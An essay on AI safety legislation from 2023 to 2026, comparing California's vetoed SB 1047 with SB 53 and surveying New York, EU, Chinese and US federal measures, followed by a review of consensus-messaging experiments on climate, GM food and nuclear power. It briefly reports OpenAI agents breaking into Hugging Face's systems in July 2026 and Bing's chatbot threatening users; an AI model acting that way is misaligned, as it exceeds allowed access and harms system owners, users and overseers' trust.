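Specialists who answered surveys mostly favoured reporting, testing and outside checks, but split over whether to slow AI development. From 2023 to 2026, legislators faced the same choices while experts still disagreed about the risk of catastrophe. California is the most useful case because its governor vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another exactly a year later, so comparing the two shows which provisions were adopted despite the disagreement.

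### California's vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage.

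Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta were also against it, but Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was in favour. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for lying to the state, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

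The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the arguments about evidence made against the bill. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had told Newsom there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom himself wanted rules "rooted in science and fact". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

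The veto is the clearest case of expert disagreement helping to stop an AI law. But Newsom had to accept or reject the whole bill, so the veto doesn't show that he would have rejected incident reporting or whistleblower protection on its own.

### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom then asked Li and two other academic and policy leaders to head a group of experts. The group's final report, published in June 2025, took no position on any bill. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, but that California would need to govern advanced AI anyway. They favoured public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

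The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also accepted more kinds of evidence than Newsom's critics had feared he would. It counted historical comparisons, simulations and theory, on the grounds that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. It found that evidence of danger had grown since the veto. One OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own publications, so the state's knowledge of the risk depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

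Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed many of the group's suggestions. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
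| Annual independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the provisions of SB 1047 that let the government and the public find out what companies are doing, and dropped the ones that could stop a company from releasing a model. For a model trained on $100 million worth of computing, the maximum fine for a first offence fell from $10 million to $1 million.

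Newsom's objection that the vetoed bill covered only the largest models also applied to SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He signed SB 53 anyway, so its lighter burden on companies probably mattered more to him than the threshold did, although the working group's report also gave him a reason to act that he had lacked a year earlier.

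Anthropic moved from lukewarm approval of SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53 before it passed. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. The companies could take these positions without changing their minds about extinction, because several AI companies already published safety frameworks and the law mostly required them to continue and their competitors to do the same.

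Audits were harder to agree on. A draft of SB 53 would have made them compulsory from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Two other California bills dealt with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries if a private body approved by the state certified their models. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. Protection from lawsuits can persuade companies to accept an audit they would otherwise oppose, but it also weakens another incentive to be careful.

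### New York, Europe and China

When Bommasani and colleagues wrote, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills to require published safety protocols and annual outside audits. New York's legislature passed its bill, the RAISE Act, the same month, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban and replaced most of the text with duties close to California's. However, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, sooner than California does, and creates an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

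The European Union went further, then postponed some of its rules. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and those with the most capable models must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The most costly rules cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, where companies must show that a system meets detailed requirements before they sell it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready and many companies complained. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that a law of July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

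The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Legislators could agree on these bans because the harm is already happening and few people defend the activity. Following the first international AI safety report, Bommasani and colleagues list both among the risks with clear and established evidence. The evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control was still growing.

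China has had something close to licensing since 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The main purpose of these requirements is political control of content, and the government did not need experts to agree about the risk of extinction before imposing them.

### Washington

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. President Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office, according to NDTV's *Trump Orders AI Developers To Share Models With Government Before Release*. Even an inexpensive measure already in force can therefore be easy to reverse, particularly if a president adopted it without Congress.

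The new administration mostly wanted fewer rules, including fewer state ones, until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Tech Policy Press, officials began to talk publicly about an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of an executive order would have required government review before release. By May the draft made review voluntary and allowed up to 90 days for it, while companies pushed for 14. Trump then postponed the signing because he thought the order might get "in the way" of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*.

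*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House order signed on 2 June, lets developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The section on models states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The 30-day limit seems to have come from bargaining, since it lies between what the draft allowed and what companies wanted. No published analysis shows that 30 days is enough time to test a model properly.

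Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all welcomed the order. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it a step in the right direction but told reporters that the government needed the power to block dangerous releases. People with very different views of the risk could accept the order partly because it created no obligations.

Congress considered stronger measures. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let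 the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is a form of if-then commitment, because the suspension begins only when an official finds a specific danger.

By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee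 to oversee the process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

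In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed a caucus on AI safety. A new federal law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

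### Whether cheap measures pass and costly ones fail

People usually read this record as showing that disclosure, incident reporting and audit requirements pass, while licensing and pauses do not. The burden ratings below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Main requirement | Burden on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Government access for up to 30 days | Very low | Signed; voluntary |
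| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Share safety-test results | Low | Cancelled in 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Publish safety plans; report incidents | Low | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Low | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Publish safety plans; report incidents | Low | Failed |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Low to moderate | Signed; voluntary |
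| EU rules for general-purpose models | Documentation; risk assessment for the most capable | Moderate | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports; emergency orders | Moderate, but high if officials issue an order | Pending |
| California SB 1047 | Audits; no unreasonably risky releases | High | Vetoed |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Detailed requirements before sale | High | Postponed |
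| Senate draft | Duty of care; power to block models | High | Under discussion in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, and a pause on advanced development | Very high | Pending |

The binding measures in force impose a low or moderate burden, and the heavier ones do not apply yet. This fits the theory of low-regret measures. The evidence for audits is weaker than for disclosure. California and New York legislators dropped mandatory audits from their 2025 laws, and the accord makes auditors optional.

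Utah's HB 286 is the main exception among the low-burden measures. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It would have burdened developers about as much as SB 53, so burden alone can't explain why SB 53 became law and HB 286 didn't. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a state senator and plans to try again to pass it.

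Some costly restrictions have also passed or might soon. In November 2026, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, mostly out of concern about local resources. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and one version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. China adopted its registration system to control content. Governments and voters are therefore willing to restrict AI at considerable cost, but they have not yet done it when the main reason was a disputed risk of catastrophe. This describes the record better than a rule that cheap measures pass.

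The failure of a handful of strong bills is only weak evidence that legislators object to strong bills in particular, because most AI bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 percent, became law. If licensing and pause bills had the same chance of passing as any other, all five in a group of five would fail more than half the time.

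The successes aren't independent either. New York largely copied California, and Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If ten more states pass versions of SB 53, that will show that the law is easy to copy, but it won't amount to ten separate tests of whether people who disagree about AI risk can agree on disclosure.

### Lobbying, federalism and the July incident

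Lobbying would produce much the same pattern as low-regret reasoning, because companies fight hardest against the measures that cost them most. Their influence is easy to see in the June order. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that the major AI companies worked directly with the White House on the order and that many wanted a shorter review. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, reportedly called Trump to warn that the May version would slow innovation.

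The companies do not always win, though. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes both defeats. If lobbying alone decided AI policy, the moratorium should have survived, since it would have cost developers nothing and spared them hundreds of state bills.

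*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that people and organisations sent to US federal agencies on 40 AI proposals. It looked for signs of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone offer little evidence that capture occurred. But a company that can negotiate an executive order with the White House has little need to persuade an agency by citing evidence in comments. The study also counts citations and does not measure which commenters got the policies they wanted.

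Federalism also explains some of the pattern. States acted because Congress hadn't, and state lawmakers who worry about driving companies away or facing a federal lawsuit have a reason to choose mild rules. The worry about lawsuits is realistic, since an executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law, according to Pillsbury (2026). Federal politics can also produce stronger rules than either side would choose alone, because companies that want one national standard may accept audits in exchange for it. The argument over the FRONTIER Act centres on that bargain. The act's original text would have blocked state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Trahan's November outline lets stricter state laws stand, so companies would get much less in return.

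In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in came after SB 53, RAISE, the EU Act and the June order, so it can't explain them, but it probably helps explain what followed. The accord commits companies to controls that stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, and members of Congress proposed bills to make companies liable for break-ins by their agents and to require a "kill switch". The Senate discussed a power to block models two months after the attack, but the only agreement anyone had signed by the end of September was voluntary.

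A change in expert opinion does not explain any of these policies well. Survey results changed only slightly over the period, and the working group that helped bring about SB 53 reported that experts still disagreed.

### Whether the measures reduce risk

No one has yet shown that any of these laws makes a catastrophe less likely. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so publishing a safety plan evidently does not prevent serious accidents. The law may still be useful, since nobody knows what would have happened without it.

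Counting incidents won't settle the question soon. Suppose 50 serious incidents happen in a year and companies report a fifth of them, so the government hears of 10. The next year, a reporting law raises the reported share to nine tenths and the true number falls to 33, so the government hears of about 30. The official count has tripled even though the law has worked. The count can also fall while incidents rise, if companies learn to describe incidents in ways that avoid the legal definition.

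Casper and colleagues give a plausible explanation of how paperwork could reduce risk. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff can use the document in court. If the law requires companies to document risks and lets courts and the public see the documents, ignoring a known danger becomes expensive. This depends on somebody reading the documents and being able to act on them. The effect is much weaker under the accord, which has no penalties, than under the kind of law Casper and colleagues propose, which would let courts compare one developer's precautions with another's.

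Proposals in the United States became stronger after the first laws passed, so legislators there show little sign so far of treating mild laws as a substitute for stronger ones.

### The case against acting early

Sceptics of early rules make two main complaints, that such rules entrench the largest companies and that they address the wrong risk.

The first rests on the fact that compliance costs are largely fixed. If reports and audits cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. At a debate in December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent state rules are especially hard on smaller businesses and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws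 would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI use.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act largely avoid this problem by exempting small developers. A start-up that builds on another company's model may still pay part of the cost through higher prices, but it won't have to write the reports. The complaint applies more to the voluntary measures. Under the accord, the signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could later become law for competitors who had no say in them. Under the June order, companies and officials jointly choose which partners get early access to the most powerful models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could use this influence against companies they dislike. His worry is reasonable, since the Defense Department had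 already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the company. There would be more reason to worry if officials could block releases.

The second complaint is that lawmakers are guessing. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand the "marginal risk" of AI, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend considering marginal risk. This is a good way to assess a model, since one that tells people only what a search engine would tell them adds little danger. But developers alone hold much of the information needed to judge marginal risk, so the argument supports making them disclose it.

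Changes in the technology have given the sceptics some support. Within months of the veto, developers were improving results by having models do more computing when answering a question, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that the same performance could be reached with less computing. As this continues, a threshold based only on training compute catches fewer of the models that matter. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are imperfect and recommend that governments remain able to change the number or replace the measure. SB 53 requires a state department to propose updates every year, but these help only if legislators adopt them.

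Casper and colleagues reply that rules about process do not depend on guessing the right risk, because registering a model or reporting an incident is useful whatever the danger turns out to be. The laws that passed depend more on that guess. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so a harm that built up gradually through thousands of small decisions would not qualify.

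### How much evidence a rule needs

These complaints reflect a disagreement about standards of evidence. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 others, including Li, argued that "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. They asked researchers to classify the risks, measure the marginal risk from AI, classify the possible policies and draw up a plan matching policies to conditions.

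Casper and colleagues find those milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. For instance, a catalogue of AI risks already existed, and nobody had said what would count as a better one. Their larger objection is that the evidence available to policymakers is biased. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a full account of why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's test scores than about its effects on society. And past success is poor evidence about rare disasters, as engineers learned when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after nine successful flights.

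They also point out that industries, most famously tobacco, have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three quotations side by side, from a doctor defending tobacco in 1965, a critic of climate policy in 1990 and the Lofgren letter of 2024, and invite the reader to guess which is which. The quotations are strikingly similar, but this proves little, because someone who correctly thought the evidence was weak would use the same words. They fairly complain that the 2024 article didn't disclose the business interests of five of its 17 writers, which is a reason to check its argument more carefully but not to reject it.

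Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had adopted nine of these and parts of five more, while the US federal government had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

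The two camps agree on this more than their papers' titles suggest. The California report, which Bommasani helped to lead, recommends several of the same measures, also because of the evidence they would generate. Neither camp thinks a government should wait for proof of catastrophe before asking companies what they know. California took roughly this position when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53.

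They still differ over substantive rules. The 2024 article puts the burden of proof on supporters of "highly committal" policy but asks for no comparable evidence from companies that want to release a powerful model. The line between process and substance is also unclear in the cases that matter most. For example, an audit is a process requirement if it only produces a report, but it amounts to a licensing requirement if a bad report stops the release.

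### A body to form consensus

In 2025, Bommasani proposed a way to narrow the disagreement itself. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but he finds no established body that forms a consensus about it. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to take on that role.

Bommasani's model is the climate panel, the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects them for expertise and for balance between regions, sexes and disciplines. The experts meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by discussion, without voting. Where they can't agree, they report the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities and can set out rival interpretations. Bommasani does not expect researchers to agree on everything, and he admits that governments have often made important policy without consulting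 scientists. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage the conference's heavy dependence on the AI industry for money and attendance. That may be optimistic, since the companies would have far more at stake in a statement about regulation than in the acceptance of a paper.

Such a body could be valuable on narrow technical questions, such as how much access an auditor needs to find a dangerous capability. Machine-learning researchers know a lot about that, and an answer would have helped the legislators who struggled with audits. But the researchers have no special expertise in how much economic growth a country should give up for safety. The record since 2023 suggests that disclosure laws don't need a general consensus on the size of the risk. Consensus might matter more for licensing or a pause, where legislators have wanted more evidence and opponents have pointed to the disagreement.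 Whether a statement of agreement would persuade legislators or their voters depends on how people respond to being told what experts think.

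## Experiments: what people do when told that experts agree or disagree

Consensus messaging means telling people what share of experts agree on a claim, to change their beliefs or their support for a policy. Psychologists have tested it mostly on climate change, usually by telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing it. Climate change should be close to a best case for consensus messaging, because the scientists agree almost completely and many people don't know it. If the message does little to raise support for climate policy, telling people about a consensus on AI risk might do little to raise support for AI policy.

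### The gateway belief model

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposed and tested the gateway belief model, the main theory of how messages about expert agreement work. In this model, a message first raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate makes them more inclined to believe that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it, and more worried about it. These beliefs and worry then increase their support for public action. Perceived agreement is called the "gateway" because the message affects everything else only through it.

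In the experiment, 1,104 Americans answered questions on scales from 0 to 100 at the start and end of an online survey. In between, most of them saw a version of the 97 percent message, such as a sentence or a pie chart, and a control group did not. At the start, the average participant thought that 67 percent of climate scientists agreed. The messages raised this estimate by 12.8 points.

The later steps were much weaker. For example, each extra point of perceived agreement was associated with 0.15 points more belief that humans cause climate change, and each extra point of worry with 0.19 points more support for action. Multiplying the published figures along every path implies that a 12.8-point rise in perceived agreement increases belief that climate change is happening by about 1.5 points, belief that humans are causing it by 1.9 points, worry by 1.3 points and support for action by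 half a point. Support already averaged 75 out of 100 before anyone saw a message.

### Whether the message itself changes support

In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, Kahan (2017) reanalysed the data and found that people who saw a message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or support for action. He argued that the original analysis had missed this because its statistical model was badly specified. The original team replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the messages had changed key beliefs directly and support for action indirectly.

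The word "indirectly" refers to mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate steps. The researchers randomly chose who saw a message, so any difference between the groups at the end is probably an effect of the message. But they could not randomly choose whose worry increased. Someone in a more agreeable mood at the end of the survey might give higher answers to every question, so worry and support would rise together even though neither caused the other. A mediation analysis can therefore show a path from worry to support even if the message did not affect support.

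But Kahan's result does not show that the effect was zero, because a survey of about 1,100 people cannot reliably detect a difference of half a point. In *The gateway belief model*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) therefore repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of whom saw the message. They added questions about the Apple Watch, drunk driving and a Star Wars film to disguise the experiment's purpose.

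This time the two groups differed on every measure. On a seven-point scale, support for action rose by 0.11 points among people who saw the message and by 0.03 in the control group, which only sorted some words, so the message added about 0.08 points. Worry rose by 0.28 points among people who saw the message and by 0.18 in the control group, so most of that increase was not due to the message.

The replication answers the criticism that support did not really change, at least in the United States, but it leaves open whether the effect is large enough to matter, which Kahan doubted.

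### The same message in 27 countries

Researchers usually report such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.47 means that the average person who saw the message scored higher than about 68 percent of those who did not. With a *d* of 0.02, that figure is 51 percent, and with no difference between the groups it would be 50 percent.

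The broadest test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), involved 10,527 people on six continents. A third of them saw the 97 percent message, a third saw a longer version and a third saw neither. The table compares the effects of the 97 percent message with those in the American replication. The published American figures are effects divided by the variation in how much people *changed* their answers, which is smaller than the variation in the answers themselves. The recalculated column uses the variation in the answers instead, which makes the two experiments easier to compare.

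| Outcome | US replication, published *d* | US replication, recalculated *d* | 27 countries, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The two experiments are more consistent than their headline results suggest. The international one found no direct effect on support, but its margin of error, from −0.03 to 0.08, includes the recalculated American figure. Its evidence against an effect was also weak, since the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect as if it had the small effect the researchers expected. Either way, the effect is so small that if half the public supports a measure, a *d* of 0.05 would raise support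 to only about 52 percent.

The longer message added that 88 percent of surveyed UN climate panel authors consider climate change a crisis, but this made no further difference to worry or support. One reason may be that participants had already guessed 84 percent. The researchers also suggest that 88 percent may not be high enough to persuade people. If so, a figure from a more divided field may not persuade them either.

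The participants were not typical of their countries. The researchers recruited them through social media, and two thirds had a university degree. People who trusted climate scientists less, or were further to the right, raised their estimates of agreement more than others, mainly because they started lower. In the American replication, conservatives also changed their estimates more than liberals. Some smaller studies have found that consensus messages make conservatives more sceptical, but these large experiments did not.

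### Other studies and other subjects

A meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified (GM) food and vaccines found similar results. A single message had an average effect of about 0.55 on perceived agreement among experts and 0.12 on belief in the scientific claim. Another meta-analysis, of several kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action. But *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that highlighting the consensus increases support. It pools evidence on the steps of the model, so the same doubt applies about whether the later steps are causal.

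People outside a laboratory rarely see a consensus statement by itself. In *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information* (2021), Rode, Iqbal and colleagues put one near the end of an article about how climate change would make beer more expensive. Among 1,048 Americans, the article raised perceived scientific agreement about as much as the statement alone did. Neither changed any other attitude to climate change.

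*When experts matter*, which surveyed 5,087 people in Spain, reports that a message about the scientific consensus on GM organisms made people more likely to believe the organisms are safe and less likely to support a ban. None of the messages about vaccines changed what people believed. Many participants had been wrong about GM organisms, so that message was new information to them.

The GM message may also have affected policy views because its claim bore directly on the policy. If GM organisms are safe, the main argument for banning them fails, whereas knowing that humans are causing climate change doesn't settle whether to tax petrol, build nuclear plants or do something else. If this explanation is right, telling people that experts consider a particular AI audit effective might increase support for audits more than telling them that experts are worried about AI.

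### Reports of disagreement

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, varied what they told 1,000 Americans about scientific certainty and asked whether they supported environmental policy. Even a small minority of sceptical scientists made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced support for addressing it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes scientists almost all agree, so a growing consensus will not win support until the sceptics are nearly silent.

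That inference is hard to reconcile with the gateway experiments, in which the average American thought only about two thirds of climate scientists agreed. People may assume that experts agree about an unfamiliar problem but not about a famous controversy. Alternatively, any mention of sceptics, however few, may make people think the problem is disputed. If familiarity is the explanation, an accurate report of disagreement about AI may reduce support less than the experiment suggests, because many people have already heard that experts disagree.

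The kind of uncertainty people hear about also matters. A meta-analysis of 43 articles on science communication distinguished disagreement among experts from gaps in knowledge and from technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error. Reports of disagreement made attitudes slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.12) but did not make the information seem less credible. Reports of gaps in knowledge made it seem slightly more credible (*d* = 0.09) and had no clear effect on attitudes. Saying that nobody knows yet may therefore reduce support less than saying that experts disagree, although both are true of AI extinction risk.

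In *“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes*, the share of scientists on each side of a dispute influenced how much agreement people perceived more than it influenced their attitudes to the topic. The study had 2,600 Americans read a mock article about a dispute over one of eight topics, including dietary salt and dark matter. The share of scientists on each side varied from all to none in 13 steps.

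Most researchers have studied what happens when perceived agreement rises. Fewer have studied how misinformation distorts it, according to a PsyPost report on one such study. If Aklin and Urpelainen are right, the tobacco companies' strategy of paying for doubt did not require many dissenting voices.

### What agreement tells people about the experts

A reader who hears that 97 percent of scientists agree may infer that the scientists are skilled and have all found the same answer, or that they share a bias. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, tested whether people make such inferences in a survey of 2,545 Americans. Participants imagined that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, they reported their own belief and rated the skill and bias of scientists on both sides.

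Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points on average on a 100-point scale. Moving from an even split to 97 percent would therefore raise belief by about 11 points. As agreement rose, people also rated the scientists who accepted human-caused climate change as more skilled (0.15 points per percentage point) and more biased (0.11 points). In Orchinik and colleagues' model, changes in how people saw the scientists accounted for 45 percent of the total effect on belief. The figures were 40 and 9 percent in two other samples, so this share is very uncertain.

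About a quarter of participants became *less* convinced as agreement rose from 50 to 99 percent, and 54 percent did as it rose from 97 to 99 percent. The second figure is not very surprising, because random variation in the answers would lower about half of them even if the two extra points made no difference. The experiment may overstate the effect of real messages, since each person saw all five levels of agreement and could easily tell what the researchers were varying.

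Some participants also read a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science. It raised belief by about 2.4 points on average across the five levels of agreement, roughly as much as ten extra points of agreement would. This may be the most useful finding for a field without a consensus, because communicators who cannot truthfully say that experts agree can still explain how experts study the problem and what their conclusions are based on.

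### A message about a majority

An experiment on nuclear power, published in 2026, offers a closer comparison with AI because it reported majority support among scientists rather than near-unanimity. In it, 1,634 Americans estimated what share of a group supported expanding nuclear power, saw the actual figure and estimated again. For some participants the group was scientists, 65 percent of whom favoured expansion in the survey used. For others it was Democrats or Republicans.

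People who read about scientists raised their estimates by about 9 points more than the others. But the mediation analysis linked this increase to less trust in science and less favourable views of nuclear power, the opposite of what the gateway model predicts. The researchers suggest that people may feel bad when they discover how little they knew. More conservative participants changed their estimates less, but in the climate experiments they changed them more.

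The result is too uncertain to show that majority messages backfire. The researchers also report that higher estimates were associated with *more* favourable views, which is hard to reconcile with the mediation analysis. Every participant saw a figure for some group, so there was no control group without a message. The researchers asked whether nuclear energy is safe, clean and cheap, not whether the government should build more plants.

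The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that people will adjust their estimates when they learn of a majority as modest as 65 percent. The adjustment can be upward or downward. A message reporting 65 percent agreement would slightly lower the estimate of someone who had assumed 67 percent, the average starting guess about climate scientists in the first gateway experiment. Campaigners therefore need to know what their audience already assumes before they publicise a majority.

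### What carries over to AI

AI specialists have no consensus on extinction risk comparable to the 97 percent figure for climate change. They agree most on measures, such as assessing risks before a release. The GM and nuclear experiments both tested messages about measures, but only the GM experiment gives some reason to think that such a message could work. Researchers would have to test messages about AI to settle the question.

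The effect of reporting disagreement probably also depends on the claim in dispute. Aklin and Urpelainen's participants became less willing to act on a problem after hearing that some scientists doubted it existed. People told that "experts disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous" might react the same way. Telling them that "experts disagree about whether advanced AI is safe" would describe the same field, but could make them more cautious because it puts the burden of proof on the developers.

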